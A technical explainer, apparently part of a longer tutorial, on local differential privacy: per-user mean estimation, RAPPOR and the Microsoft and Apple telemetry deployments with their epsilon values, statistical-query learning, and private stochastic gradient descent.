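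In practice, people hold different numbers of messages, and *Distribution-Aware Mean Estimation under User-level Local Differential Privacy* (Pla, Richard and Vono, 2024) adapts the method to this case. People with few messages would vote almost at random, so they enter a blank row and randomize that, which keeps the collector from seeing who abstained. In the second stage, they pull their own average toward the middle of the chosen range, by an amount that depends on how few messages they have, so that their less accurate averages stay inside the range. The collector can then correct for the pull if the distribution of message counts across the population is known.

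The assumption that everybody draws from the same population is harder to relax. If half the people put an emoji in 10% of their messages and the other half in 50%, the votes will select a range around one group's rate, which cuts off the other group. A range wide enough for both groups doesn't shrink as T grows, so the noise doesn't shrink either. Extra messages would give the collector more information about each person's habits, but the accuracy of the estimated population average would still depend on how many people took part. Kent and colleagues treat a version of this problem separately, with people who draw from different components of a mixture. If a fact doesn't vary within a person, such as a date of birth, a thousand copies of it give no more information than one.

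### Where extra observations stop helping

Even under the favorable assumption, the error cannot fall to zero while the number of people stays fixed. Suppose the true share is either 10% or 90%, and each of 25 people has enough messages to know which. At ε = 0.1, they still have to randomize their reports. The two-city argument of the previous section, applied with the largest possible difference between the cities, gives a total variation distance of at most 0.26 between the distributions of the 25 reports in the two cases. Any test therefore has an average error of at least 37%. Taking the majority of the 25 randomized yes/no answers is wrong about 40% of the time. With 1,000 such people, the majority is still wrong 6% of the time.

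Kent and colleagues prove a general version. For the average of one quantity between −1 and 1, and ε up to about 1, the squared error is at least of order

e^(−12nε²),

however large T is. The limit holds even at infinite T, where everybody knows the average perfectly. It comes from the possibility of a large mistake, since with n reports there is always some probability, exponentially small in nε², of confusing two values that are far apart.

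Together, the two results show that the error falls as 1/(nTε²) until T is exponentially large in nε², and then stops falling. Kent and colleagues call this a phase transition. Beyond that point, people discard their surplus observations under their method, because using them would make the intervals so narrow and numerous that some wrong interval would probably win the vote by chance.

The constants in the exponents are far from settled. With 10,000 people at ε = 0.1, the proved lower bound on the error is e^(−1200), which is negligible. The general voting method that Kent and colleagues analyze for infinite T guarantees a squared error of only about e^(−nε²/30), which is too weak to be useful in the same setting. The floor can matter even when the lower bound is negligible. In a simulation with 500 people and T observations each, for T between 100 and 10,000, the locating method kept pace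 with a benchmark of 500·T separately protected observations at ε = 1, 2 and 4. At ε = 0.5, where the lower bound is e^(−1500), it fell behind because the vote no longer found the right interval reliably.

The error floor depends on how many possible answers the collector has to tell apart. The number of answers that reports from n people can distinguish is at most exponential in nε². Estimating one average to within Δ requires distinguishing about 1/Δ answers, so the floor can be exponentially small in nε². Estimating d averages requires distinguishing about (1/Δ)^d answers, which reduces the exponent to the order of nε²/d, so the error reaches its floor at a much smaller T. For a whole density curve, the number of answers is exponential in a power of 1/Δ. The error for the smooth curve in the last table of the previous section therefore falls as (nTε²)^(−1/2) until T reaches about (nε²)³,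 then levels off at about (nε²)^(−2).

Allowing a small failure probability δ doesn't remove the floor. Kent and colleagues find the same bounds, up to constants, as long as δ is at most about ε/(n log n).

### When one person can find the pattern alone

Having many observations from each person can do more than make up for having fewer people. Finding which few of d averages differ from zero is impossible under local privacy when each person holds one observation and d is as large as nε², because nobody knows in advance which averages these are and the reports are too noisy for the collector to find out.

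Suppose at most s of the d averages differ from zero. A person with many observations can look for these in their own data. In the method of Kent and colleagues, half the people compute their own d averages and flag the ones that are clearly not zero. Each person's device then draws a random sign, plus or minus, for each of the d averages and makes the signs public. It adds up the signs of the flagged averages, cuts off the total if it is too large, adds Laplace noise and sends this one number. To check an average, the collector multiplies each person's number by that person's sign for that average and takes the mean. The mean is near 1 if people flagged the average, because its sign multiplied by itself is always 1 and the other signs cancel, and near 0 if they didn't. The other half of the people then estimate only the averages the collector selected.

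When d is well above nε², the squared error is of order s/T, up to logarithms, until it reaches a floor of order e^(−nε²/s). The number of unimportant averages affects the error only through a logarithm. This holds when T is above roughly s·log(d) and nε² is large compared with s·log(d). Data from nT people with one observation each would give a squared error of order sd/(nTε²), which is larger whenever d exceeds nε². In a simulation, Kent and colleagues let both n and T grow as √(10d·log d), so 1,000 averages meant 262 people with 262 observations each. As d increased, their method's error fell, while the error of the method for single observations stayed well above zero.

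The person-level method is more accurate here even though it gives the stronger guarantee. Its ε covers all of a person's observations together, whereas in the comparison each observation has its own ε. By contrast, when a trusted collector estimates ordinary averages, protecting whole people always adds more noise than protecting the same number of separate observations, according to earlier work by Levy and colleagues that Kent and colleagues cite.

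For privacy, a person counts as one data point because all their data form one input, and one ε limits what the reports reveal about any of it. The number of people, n, also limits how much information the reports can carry, so the error has a floor however many messages each person has. Still, a thousand messages from each person are more useful than one. When people resemble each other, extra messages help about as much as extra people, up to constants and logarithms, until the number of messages per person, T, is enormous. When the problem is to find a few important quantities among many, extra messages can help more than extra people.

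### Asking the same question every day

A person who sends one report at the end of the month can summarize the whole month first. But many collectors want new figures every day, and each daily report adds to the person's privacy loss.

Suppose the health department asks people every day for 31 days whether they use a drug, and everybody tosses fresh coins each time. Each report has ε = ln 3, so the total ε is 31 × ln 3, or about 34. A man who uses the drug sends about 23 "yes" reports and 8 "no" reports. The 15 extra "yes" reports raise the odds that he uses it by a factor of 3^15, or about 14 million. If the department went by the majority of each person's 31 reports, it would misjudge about one person in 770.

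*Memoization*, the method RAPPOR uses, prevents this. The man's phone stores one randomized answer and sends it on all 31 days, so the total stays at ln 3. The department's estimate is less accurate as a result. If the phone randomized the answer again each day, averaging the 31 daily estimates would cut the noise by a factor of √31, or about 5.6. With stored answers, the error is the same every day, so averaging doesn't reduce it.

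The protection weakens when a person's true answer changes. Suppose the man starts using the drug on day 12. His phone stores one answer for "no" and another for "yes". With probability 5/8 these differ, so his report flips on day 12. A report never flips if the true answer stays the same, so the department knows for certain that his answer changed, although not in which direction. Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin (2017) acknowledge in *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* that memoization violates differential privacy for this reason.

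Values that change steadily are harder to protect. Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014), in *RAPPOR*, give the example of a person's age in days. The value changes and is randomized again each day, but it always depends on the same date of birth, so after enough days the collector can work out that date. Erlingsson and colleagues suggest stopping after a set number of reports or adding more and more noise. People who take part on several devices or accounts also get several stored answers to the same question.

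### What Google, Microsoft and Apple did

Google's RAPPOR stores randomized bits and randomizes them again for each report. Someone who sees only one report therefore learns less from it. The second randomization also prevents tracking, because a stored row of 128 random bits, sent unchanged every day, would identify the browser as well as a serial number would.

Erlingsson and colleagues give the guarantee for both layers. Each value sets up to h bits to 1 in the row, and the browser replaces each stored bit with a coin toss with probability f. However many reports someone collects about an unchanging value, the total ε is at most

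2h · ln((1 − f/2)/(f/2)).

When Google collected home pages from about 14 million Chrome users a day, it set h = 2 and f = 0.75. This gives a total ε of 2.04 for each home page, and the second layer lowers ε to 0.53 for a single report. These values give more privacy than the earlier settings, which had an ε of 4.4 or 7.8. Google was looking for malicious software that changes people's settings, and it could still detect any site that more than about 14,000 users had as their home page. It found 31 unexpected home pages.

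Microsoft wanted to know how many seconds people spend in each app, a number that changes daily. Plain memoization would store a separate answer for each new number, and the collector could average these answers. Ding and colleagues therefore round the number first, and each device chooses its own random rounding rule. In the simplest version, each device picks a secret threshold at random between 0 and 24 hours and keeps it. Usage below the threshold counts as 0, and anything else counts as 24 hours. Two hours of use counts as 24 on one device in twelve, so the average over all devices is right. Ding and colleagues prove that the rounding does not reduce accuracy.

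The device stores one randomized bit for 0 and one for 24. If a woman's use varies between one and three hours a day, there is a one in twelve chance that her threshold falls within that range. Otherwise, her device sends the same bit every day. The method also works for age in days, because a person's bit can change at most once, at an age the device chose at random.

The guarantee is weaker than local differential privacy. Two people are hard to tell apart only if they switch between the same number of rounded values on the same days. Ding and colleagues counted how many people shared such a pattern in 31 days of data from 3 million users of two apps. More than 2 million shared the most common pattern, which was never to switch. But between 1% and 5% had a pattern that at most one other person shared. The collector could not tell what these people had been doing, but it could see that their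 behavior was unusual.

To blur the days on which people switch, each device also flips its stored bit at random before sending it. In Windows 10, Microsoft collected a report every six hours with ε = 1 for the stored bit and a 20% chance of a flip. Ding and colleagues put the resulting ε for one round at 0.686, although their formula gives 0.57 for these settings. They give an ε of 1.672 for all apps together. That value doesn't grow with the number of apps, because nobody can spend more than six hours in total on apps in a six-hour period.

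Ding and colleagues also describe a danger in storing detailed answers. Suppose the device stores a long row of random bits for each range of usage and sends the row that matches each day's usage. If the collector learns from another source how much someone used an app on one day, then whenever the same row comes in again, the collector knows that usage was in the same range. Sending only one or a few bits avoids this, because many ranges then share the same stored answer.

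Apple instead randomized each item separately, and at first it did not publish its ε. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked it out by taking apart the software and watching what it stored and sent. Each emoji, new word or other item had an ε of 1 or 2, in line with the academic literature, but the total depended on how many items the device sent, which a daily allowance limited. For the four features Apple had announced, the allowance came to a total ε of 16 a day. It renewed every day with no lifetime limit, and any unused part carried over, so a person who used no emoji for 20 days could then send 20 emoji reports within two days.

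One of the four features wasn't working on the Mac, so the actual maximum privacy loss was 6 a day on macOS 10.12.3. It was 14 a day on iOS 10.1.1. In a test version of iOS 11, Tang and colleagues found that the daily allowance had risen by at least 29. They praised Apple for using differential privacy, but asked it to publish its settings and let people change them.

Apple later published some values of ε. The 2022 version of its *Differential Privacy Overview* lists an ε of 4 for Lookup Hints and for QuickType, which suggests words as people type, and a limit of two contributions a day for each. If each contribution uses the full 4, the total for each feature can reach 8 a day.

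| Deployment | ε for one report | Worst-case total over 31 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome home pages, 2014 | 0.53 | 2.04, if the home page stays the same |
| Windows app use, 2017 | 0.686 per app, 1.672 for all apps | No single figure; depends on how often the rounded value changes |
| macOS 10.12.3, four features | 1 or 2 | 186 |
| iOS 10.1.1, four features | 1 or 2 | 434 |
| Apple QuickType, 2022 | 4 | 248 |

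*The totals for Apple multiply the daily maximum by 31.*

The totals for Apple overstate what the company would learn about most people. They are calculated as if each person used the whole allowance and every report were about the same fact. A person who types different emoji every day reveals many small facts instead. But someone who types the same unusual emoji daily is in much the same position as the man with the drug question.

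Apple's defense is that nobody can link one person's reports. According to Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, the guarantee is item-level, meaning it covers each event, such as typing an emoji. Devices send reports once a day without an identifier, and the server immediately discards IP addresses and any link between records, so Apple can't tell whether an emoji report and a website report came from the same person. If this works as described, the values of ε never add up in practice. But people have to trust Apple to discard the links, which is the kind of trust the local model was supposed to make unnecessary. Tang and colleagues left open how much this separation reduces the privacy loss.

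Apple's deployment reaches hundreds of millions of users, according to *Differentially Private Heavy Hitter Detection using Federated Analytics*, a page on its research site. These documents don't show which settings Apple, Google or Microsoft uses in 2026. Google's figures date from 2014 and Microsoft's from 2017, and Apple gave no ε for the custom emoji system it described in 2025.

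## Learning a model from statistical queries

Besides summarizing a population with shares, app times or emoji counts, a collector may want a rule that predicts something about people who never took part, such as which patients will react badly to a medicine. Ordinarily, the collector would look for a pattern in thousands of records, each listing a patient's characteristics and whether the reaction occurred. A collector in the local model has no such records but can still get good estimates of averages, and many methods of fitting a rule need only these estimates.

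### Asking only for averages

*Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) formalized this kind of learning as the *statistical query model*. The collector picks a tolerance τ and a function g that turns one person's whole record into a number, and receives some value within τ of the average of g over the population. For example, the collector might ask what share of people are over 60 and had the reaction, with a tolerance of 2 percentage points. The collector can make many queries but never sees a record.

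The answer to a query may be off by any amount up to the tolerance τ. A learning method fits the model only if it produces a rule that is wrong about at most a share α of new people, even when the permitted answers are as misleading as possible. The tolerance can't be extremely small, because estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² people even without privacy.

Kearns introduced statistical queries to deal with wrong labels, not to protect privacy. A single wrong label can mislead a method that reacts to individual records, but a collector who knows the fraction η of wrong labels can correct an average. The correction divides by 1 − 2η, which is the 2p − 1 of randomized response with η = 1 − p. The same arithmetic therefore covers people who randomize only their label and reveal the rest of their record. This loses much less accuracy than randomizing the whole record, which is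 the case treated here. According to *On Theoretical Limits of Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (2025), n people who randomize only their label give roughly the same accuracy as nε² ordinary records when ε is small.

Practically every kind of rule that researchers knew how to learn efficiently from examples turned out to be learnable from statistical queries as well. The notable exception was parity functions, which no collector can learn efficiently in this way. Several familiar methods fit the model after small changes:

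- A *conjunction* predicts the outcome when several conditions all hold. The collector can find it with one query for each condition that might belong to it.
- The *perceptron* gives each characteristic a weight and adds up the weighted characteristics to make a prediction. It improves the weights by adding up the records that it currently gets wrong, with a plus or minus sign according to the correct outcome. That sum is a multiple of an average, in which people whose outcome the perceptron already predicts correctly count as zero.
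- *k-means* sorts people into k clusters by the nearest of k centers, then moves each center to the average of its cluster. The average for a cluster is the ratio of two queries. One asks for the average of a measurement that counts as zero outside the cluster, and the other asks for the cluster's share of the population.
- *Gradient descent* improves a model by repeatedly estimating in which direction the average error falls fastest.

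Kasiviswanathan and colleagues note that the collector can write down in advance all the queries needed to learn a conjunction, whereas the perceptron and k-means seem to need queries that depend on earlier answers. This makes the perceptron and k-means slower to run on real people, though the privacy guarantee is the same.

### Getting the answers from people

To use any of these methods in the local model, the collector replaces each answer with an estimate from randomized reports. Suppose the method asks t queries whose functions take values between −b and b.

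1. For each query, the collector picks a fresh group of people who have not answered any earlier query, and sends them g.
2. Each person's device computes g on the person's own record. It rounds the value to b or −b at random, with odds that make the rounded value right on average. If g is already b or −b, nothing changes.
3. The device sends the rounded value by randomized response.
4. The collector averages the reports and multiplies by (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1).
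5. The collector gives this estimate to the learning method, which produces either the next query or the finished rule.

Each person answers only once, so that answer can use the whole of ε. Since g takes the whole record as input, the report protects the person's characteristics as well as the outcome.

The number of people follows from a standard limit on how far an average strays. After the correction, each report equals c or −c, where c = b(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1). By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m such reports is off by more than τ with probability at most 2·exp(−mτ²/(2c²)). The learning method may fail if even one answer is off by more than τ. To keep the total probability of failure at β, the collector allows each of the t answers a probability of β/t, which takes

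m = 2b² · ((e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1))² · ln(2t/β)/τ²

people per query. For ε up to about 1, the total over all t groups is of order

t · log(t/β) · b²/(ε²τ²).

Kasiviswanathan and colleagues proved this sample requirement for a version in which people add Laplace noise to g, and that version needs nearly twice as many people at ε = 1. They also proved the converse, that statistical queries can simulate any local method, so a collector can't get around the model's limits with a more elaborate randomizer.

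### A rule with three conditions

Suppose the health department has ten yes/no facts about each patient, such as whether they are over 60. The department doesn't know that the reaction occurs exactly in people who are over 60, have kidney disease and take the medicine without food. The rule could require any of the ten facts to be true or to be false, so there are twenty possible conditions.

For each condition, the department asks what share of people had the reaction without meeting the condition. This share is zero if the condition belongs to the rule and usually above zero if it doesn't. The department removes every condition whose share is clearly above zero, and the remaining conditions form the rule.

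A person answers each query with +1 if they had the reaction but fail the condition, and −1 otherwise. The department sets τ = 0.05, which for an average of ±1 values is 2.5 percentage points of the population, and strikes out a condition if the estimated share of +1 answers is above 2.5%. It never strikes out a true condition, because the estimate for a share of zero can't exceed 2.5%. A false condition can survive only if its actual share is 5% or less. If each fact is true of half the patients, independently of the others, one patient in eight has the reaction. Half of those patients fail any given condition about an unrelated fact. That is 6.25% of all patients, so the department strikes out every such condition and finds the exact rule.

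With ε = 1 and β = 0.05, the formula gives about 25,000 people per query, or 500,000 for all twenty queries. A department with raw records could use the same people for every query and would need only about 5,300.

The ratio between these numbers is about 94. Noise in the reports accounts for a factor of 4.7, which is ((e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1))² at ε = 1. The remaining factor of 20 comes from using a new group of people for each query. Splitting ε over all twenty queries would again be worse, requiring about 8.6 million people.

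| ε | People in all, τ = 0.05 | People in all, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,780,000 | 44,600,000 |
| 1 | 501,000 | 12,500,000 |
| 2 | 184,000 | 4,600,000 |
| 4 | 115,000 | 2,900,000 |
| No privacy, reusable records | 5,300 | 134,000 |

*Twenty ±1-valued queries, β = 0.05, one query per person.*

A larger ε removes the noise factor but not the factor of 20. When ε is above about 3, having each person answer more than one query reduces the total. At ε = 4, two answers per person at ε = 2 each would reduce the total for τ = 0.05 to about 92,000.

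The last column matters because real facts are rarely independent. If nearly all the patients with the reaction also have high blood pressure, a false condition about blood pressure may survive, and the rule will then miss the few who don't. Each false condition that survives can add up to τ to the rule's error, the share of people it gets wrong. With ten facts the error could reach 10τ in the worst case, so a tolerance of 0.05 guarantees almost nothing, and the department would need τ = 0.01 to be sure of an error below 10%. It could use fewer people if it knew more about how the facts are related.

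Kearns proved that a collector can't avoid this by asking a few queries with a loose tolerance. The *VC dimension* of a class of rules is the largest d for which the rules can label some set of d people in every possible way. For some populations, any method for learning a class with VC dimension d needs at least about d/log d queries, with tolerances no larger than the order of α. Because each query needs a fresh group, the total number of people must be at least on the order of d/(ε²α²). Halving the permitted error therefore takes four times as many people, whereas a collector with accurate raw examples would need only about twice as many.

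### When one group can answer many queries

Without privacy, the number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries. Kearns used this to learn conjunctions in which only a few of a long list of facts matter. The advantage disappears when each query goes to a fresh group of people. If the department had 1,000 facts instead of ten, a collector with raw records would need about 9,000 people instead of 5,300, while the local model at ε = 1 would require 85 million instead of 500,000.

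A better design can't remove this growth in general. In the case discussed earlier, where at most one of d averages differs from zero and the questions are fixed in advance, Duchi and colleagues also show that for some populations the worst of the d estimates must be off by at least the order of

√(d · log d/(n(e^ε − 1)²)).

To reduce this error to τ when ε is small, the collector needs at least on the order of d·log d/(ε²τ²) people. Using a fresh group for each query requires the same order of people, so for an arbitrary list of queries, other methods can improve only the constant factor.

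The collector can do much better when a person's answers restrict each other. Suppose the department wants the share of patients in each of twenty age bands. Each patient belongs to exactly one band, so a "yes" to one query means "no" to the other nineteen. With optimized unary encoding, everyone can report on all the bands at once, at four times the noise variance of a single yes/no question. Splitting the patients into twenty groups, one per band, would make the variance twenty times as large. The number of people needed to get every estimate right at once then grows only with the logarithm of the number of bands. Duchi and colleagues proved that randomized response achieves the best possible order of accuracy for such category shares.

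The factor also disappears if the squares of a person's answers add up to at most a fixed limit, however many answers there are. Gradients meet this condition once a device caps their length.

The number of queries also grows with the number of rounds. A run of k-means with five clusters, ten measurements per person and twenty rounds requires 1,100 queries. With τ = 0.05, ε = 1 and β = 0.05, using a fresh group for each query would take about 44 million people. Requiring every answer to be accurate to within τ therefore takes a lot of people, and gradient descent can avoid that requirement.

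### Randomizing a gradient

A predictive model has d adjustable numbers called weights. For a given person, the *loss* measures how badly the model predicts the outcome, and the *gradient* is a list of d numbers giving the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. To reduce the average loss over the population, the collector repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the average gradient. Each step requires d statistical queries, one for each number in the average gradient.

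The steps don't have to be accurate one by one. If each gradient estimate is right on average, errors in different steps are as likely to push the weights one way as the other, and they largely cancel over a long run. *Stochastic gradient descent* uses this fact to take a step after every single record. Duchi and colleagues adapted it to the local model, with one person for each step:

1. The collector sends the current weights to the next person.
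2. The person's device computes the gradient of the loss on its owner's record. The gradient must have a known maximum size.
3. The device randomizes the whole list of d slopes as one value, using all of ε, and sends the result.
4. The collector multiplies the report by a step size, which shrinks as the run goes on, and subtracts it from the weights.
5. After the last person, the collector averages all the sets of weights along the way.

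A slope doesn't need its own share of ε, because the randomizer hides the list as a whole. If the list has a maximum length r, the device can use the sphere method described earlier for lists in a ball. For large d the radius of the sphere is about

r · (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) · √(πd/2).

At ε = 1 and d = 100, a report is about 27 times as long as the longest possible gradient, and almost all of it is noise. The collector can still use the report because the noise has mean zero.

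If instead each slope is limited to between −r and r, the device can first round every slope to r or −r at random, so that the rounded slope equals the original on average. It then considers all lists of d entries in which each entry is B or −B, where B is larger than r. With probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), it sends a random list from those that agree in sign with the rounded gradient in at least half of their entries. Otherwise, it sends a random list from those that agree in at most half. B is of order r√d/ε. For ten slopes at ε = 1, it is about 11r.

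The cube method does not avoid the loss of accuracy that comes from using a fresh group for each query. For twenty ±1-valued queries at ε = 1, its variance per query is about 209/n, compared with 94/n when each group answers one query. Both variances grow at the same rate with the number of queries d, but the cube method has the larger constant here.

Laplace noise on each slope does worse as d grows, as it does for averages of lists in a ball. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Online Local Private Learning with SGD*, saw this effect in simulations with 300,000 people. Laplace noise at ε = 3 and Gaussian noise of roughly similar strength gave about equally accurate weights with five characteristics, but Gaussian noise was clearly better with ten. Gaussian noise requires a small failure probability δ, while the sphere method gets the same rate without one.

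### How accurate the weights are

The theory is most complete for *convex* problems, in which the average loss has no false valleys where the descent could get stuck. Linear and logistic regression are convex, but neural networks generally aren't. If the loss also curves upward in every direction by at least some minimum amount, there is one best set of weights, and the squared distance from it falls in proportion to

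d/(nε²)

for gradients of limited length, or d²/(nε²) if only the individual slopes are limited. Duchi and colleagues proved that no locally private method can improve on the second rate for logistic regression with d characteristics coded as ±1, even one that adapts its questions to earlier reports. Without privacy, the squared error is of order d/n, so the effective sample size is again of order nε²/d.

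The constants make this loss larger than the formula suggests. Suppose a logistic regression uses ten ±1-valued characteristics that only weakly predict the outcome, with a million people and ε = 1. With raw records, each weight would have a typical error of 0.002. With the sphere method, Duchi and colleagues' result for large n gives an error of 0.033, so the estimated effect of a characteristic on the odds of the outcome would typically be off by about 7%. The million reports give about the same accuracy as 3,600 raw records, or about 310 if Laplace noise is added to each slope instead. With 100 characteristics, the sphere method's error would be 0.11 per weight, and the million reports would be equivalent to about 340 raw records, which is barely enough to fit 100 weights.

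When the loss doesn't curve upward everywhere, several sets of weights may be equally good, so researchers measure the *excess loss*, the gap between the fitted model's average loss and the lowest possible. Shi and colleagues analyze step sizes that shrink as i^(−c), where i counts the people so far. With c = 1/2, the average of the weights over all steps has an excess loss of order 1/√n. If the collector also scales the steps to suit the noise, their bound becomes about √(d/(nε²)), up to a logarithmic factor. Reaching an excess loss of α therefore takes about d/(ε²α²) people. Their best bound for the final weights falls only as n^(−1/3).

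These rates assume that gradients have a maximum size. Systems usually impose one by *clipping*, which shortens any gradient that is too long but can distort the model. In a logistic regression with three characteristics by Shi and colleagues, clipping made the weights systematically too high, and data from more people would not have corrected this. They avoided the error by counting people with unusually large measurements less, which limits the gradients without shifting the best weights. Their method also lets each person choose their own ε, since nobody reports more than once.

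Daniely and Feldman (2018) point out in *Locally Private Learning without Interaction Requires Separation* that gradient descent for convex problems can also run on ordinary statistical queries. It can therefore learn only what the statistical query model allows, but it needs data from far fewer people than a simulation that requires an accurate answer at every step.

### Randomizing the record once

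With private gradients, each report depends on the model's current weights, so the collector can't use it to fit a different model later. A collector who doesn't yet know what to fit may prefer to have each person randomize their whole record once, and then store the noisy records. In 2016, Duchi and colleagues advised against this for most models, because computing a gradient generally requires a person's true characteristics.

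Training on noisy records as if they were accurate gives a wrong model however many people there are. Suppose a linear model predicts an outcome y from characteristics x with weights θ, and each characteristic carries independent noise of variance σ². On average, the noise raises the squared error by σ² times the sum of the squared weights, so minimizing this inflated error shrinks the weights toward zero. The collector can correct this by subtracting the same amount before minimizing. To correct for randomized outcomes, the collector multiplies the loss for the reported outcome by e^ε/(e^ε − 1) and subtracts 1/(e^ε − 1) times the loss for the opposite outcome.

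*Learning with Locally Private Examples by Inverse Weierstrass Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Dufraiche, Mangold and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a wide class of losses. They work out how Gaussian noise changes the average of any sufficiently smooth function, then reverse the change. For strongly convex problems, the squared error of the weights falls as 1/n, as it does with private gradients, although it can grow faster with the number of characteristics. The ordinary loss for logistic regression falls outside the class, so they use an approximation for it.

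### Experiments with whole records

Dufraiche and colleagues tested their method on US census survey data from the five largest states. They predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, using 668,859 records, and whether a person has health insurance, using 883,984. They trained on 80% of the records, with three or four characteristics such as age and education, and set ε = 2 for the characteristics and outcome together, with δ = 0.00001. These settings require so much noise that, even if nearly all of ε went to the characteristics, the noise in each one would have a standard deviation almost five times the largest possible length of the vector of characteristics.

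Ordinary training on the noisy records settled at a clearly higher loss than training on the real ones, and adding more records did not help. The corrected method ended close to the loss without privacy. The remaining gap came from random error, since it vanished when the fitted models were averaged over 100 draws of the noise. The result supports the theory, but only for very short records. The tests on artificial data used ε = 2 for records with two characteristics and raised it to 5 for records with ten.

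Shi and colleagues used private gradients to train a model that predicts a person's health insurance charges from about ten characteristics, including age, smoking and medical history. They trained on 800,000 synthetic US records and tested on another 200,000. They measured privacy by μ, where telling two inputs apart is as hard as telling whether a single number came from a bell curve centered at 0 or one centered at μ. When μ was 1 or more, the linear model's error was comparable to that of training without privacy. At μ = 2, the error had stabilized after about 10,000 people.

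The ε that corresponds to that guarantee depends on the choice of δ. Shi and colleagues give μ = 1 as equivalent to ε = 2 with δ = 0.021, but that δ is far too large for a dataset of this size. If δ has to be one in a million, their formula gives an ε of about 4.9. The records were also synthetic, and may follow a simple pattern more closely than real ones.

The number of people per characteristic goes a long way toward explaining when such training works.

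| Experiment | Training records per characteristic | Privacy | Result against no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dufraiche and colleagues, income | over 130,000 | ε = 2, δ = 0.00001 | Loss close to it |
| Shi and colleagues, insurance charges | over 70,000 | about ε = 4.9, δ = 0.000001 | Regression error comparable |
| Duchi and colleagues, censored posts, 24 words | about 7,900 | ε = 1 | 43% wrong against 35% |
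| Duchi and colleagues, censored posts, 458 words | about 400 | ε = 1 | 44% wrong against 26% |

*The blog-post figures come from the experiment described earlier.*

The tasks, measures and values of ε differ, so the table doesn't establish a threshold, but the effective sample size nε²/d predicts its order. Training a model with ten weights is feasible with nearly a million participants. A model with hundreds of weights needs many more people or a much larger ε, and training an ordinary neural network with millions of weights is infeasible at ε = 1 unless most of the model comes from public data.

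Even a finished model becomes less accurate when the collector uses it on locally randomized data. *Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (Ha, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) tests a classifier trained on public data to sort photographs into ten classes. Each photograph becomes a list of 64 numbers, the person's device randomizes the list, and the collector runs the classifier on the result. Without noise, the classifier is right about 89% of the time. With a refined version of the sphere method, it is right about 37% of the time at ε = 10 and about 12% at ε = 1, where guessing would give 10%.

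The collector wants an answer about one photograph, so it cannot average out the noise over many people. If the ten classes are equally common, the odds bound implies that no method can exceed 23% accuracy at ε = 1. At larger ε, however, most of the loss comes from the design. Because the classifier is public, the device could run it on the true list and send only the resulting class, using k-ary randomized response.

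| ε | Randomize the 64 numbers, then classify | Classify on the device, then randomize the class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 22% |
| 5 | 23% | 84% |
| 10 | 37% | 89% |

*Share of photographs classified correctly. The last column is a calculation that assumes 89% accuracy before randomization.*

Ha and colleagues improve the first approach by finding the directions in which a change to the 64 numbers most affects the classifier, then shifting noise from those directions to ones that matter less. On brightness-corrupted photographs at ε = 7.5, this raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points for the sphere-type randomizers and 8 for Laplace noise. The collector must know the classifier in advance to use their method, and can then usually do better by sending the question to the device and collecting only a randomized answer, as in the query model. Randomizing the whole list makes sense mainly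 when the collector wants to keep it for uses not yet decided.

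## What cannot be learned under local privacy

A collector can't get around the limits of statistical queries by using more elaborate randomizers. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues proved this by showing that statistical queries are enough to simulate any local protocol, including one whose questions depend on earlier reports. Any rule that is too hard to learn from statistical queries is therefore too hard to learn with any local protocol.

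### Imitating a report with a query

Suppose the collector asks a randomly chosen person to run a randomizer R. Let p(w) be the probability that the report is w, averaged over everyone who could have been chosen. The imitator cannot ask anyone, but it only has to produce each w with probability p(w). It can run R on an invented record, such as one with a zero in every field.

1. Run R on the invented record and call the result w. Let q(w) be the probability that this record produces w.
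2. Use one statistical query to estimate p(w), which is the population average of Pr[R(z) = w] over records z.
3. Accept w with probability p(w)/(e^ε · q(w)). Otherwise, discard it and start again.

Each try accepts w with probability q(w) · p(w)/(e^ε · q(w)) = p(w)/e^ε, so accepted reports follow the distribution p. Step 3 relies on the privacy guarantee that p(w) is at most e^ε · q(w), which keeps the acceptance probability from exceeding 1. Since the p(w) add up to 1, a try succeeds with probability e^−ε, and a report takes e^ε tries on average, which is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and 3,000 at ε = 8.

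In the drug survey at ε = ln 3, the randomizer turns an invented record of "no" into a "yes" a quarter of the time. If 10% of people use the drug, 30% of real reports are "yes", so the imitator accepts a "yes" with probability 0.30/(3 × 0.25) = 0.4 and a "no" with probability 0.70/(3 × 0.75) ≈ 0.31. On average, one try in three succeeds, and 30% of the accepted reports are "yes", as with real reports.

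The imitator knows p(w) only to within the tolerance of the query. To keep the values of the query between −1 and 1, the imitator asks for the average of

g(z) = (Pr[R(z) = w] − q(w))/(q(w)(e^ε − e^−ε)).

Undoing this scaling turns an error of τ in the answer into an error of τ · q(w)(e^ε − e^−ε) in p(w). Because q(w) is at most e^ε · p(w), the estimate is off by a fraction of at most e^(2ε)τ. If the protocol collects t reports, and the total variation distance between the imitation and the real thing may be at most β, each report can use up β/t of it. A fractional error of β/(3t) in p(w) is small enough for that, so the imitator needs a tolerance of

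τ = β/(3e^(2ε)t).

If one person reports several times, all the reports depend on the same record, so the imitator has to draw each new report from its distribution given that person's earlier reports. The probability of a report under this distribution is a ratio of two averages, so each try takes two queries instead of one.

### What the equivalence covers

Together, the simulations in the two directions prove that a local protocol can learn a class of rules with a polynomial number of reports if and only if a statistical query learner can do so with a polynomial number of queries and tolerances that aren't exponentially small. Polynomial here means bounded by a fixed power of the size of a record, 1/α and similar quantities. The equivalence also holds for computing time, as long as a computer can quickly calculate the probability of each report under each input. According to Kasiviswanathan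 and colleagues, every local protocol in the literature at the time met this condition.

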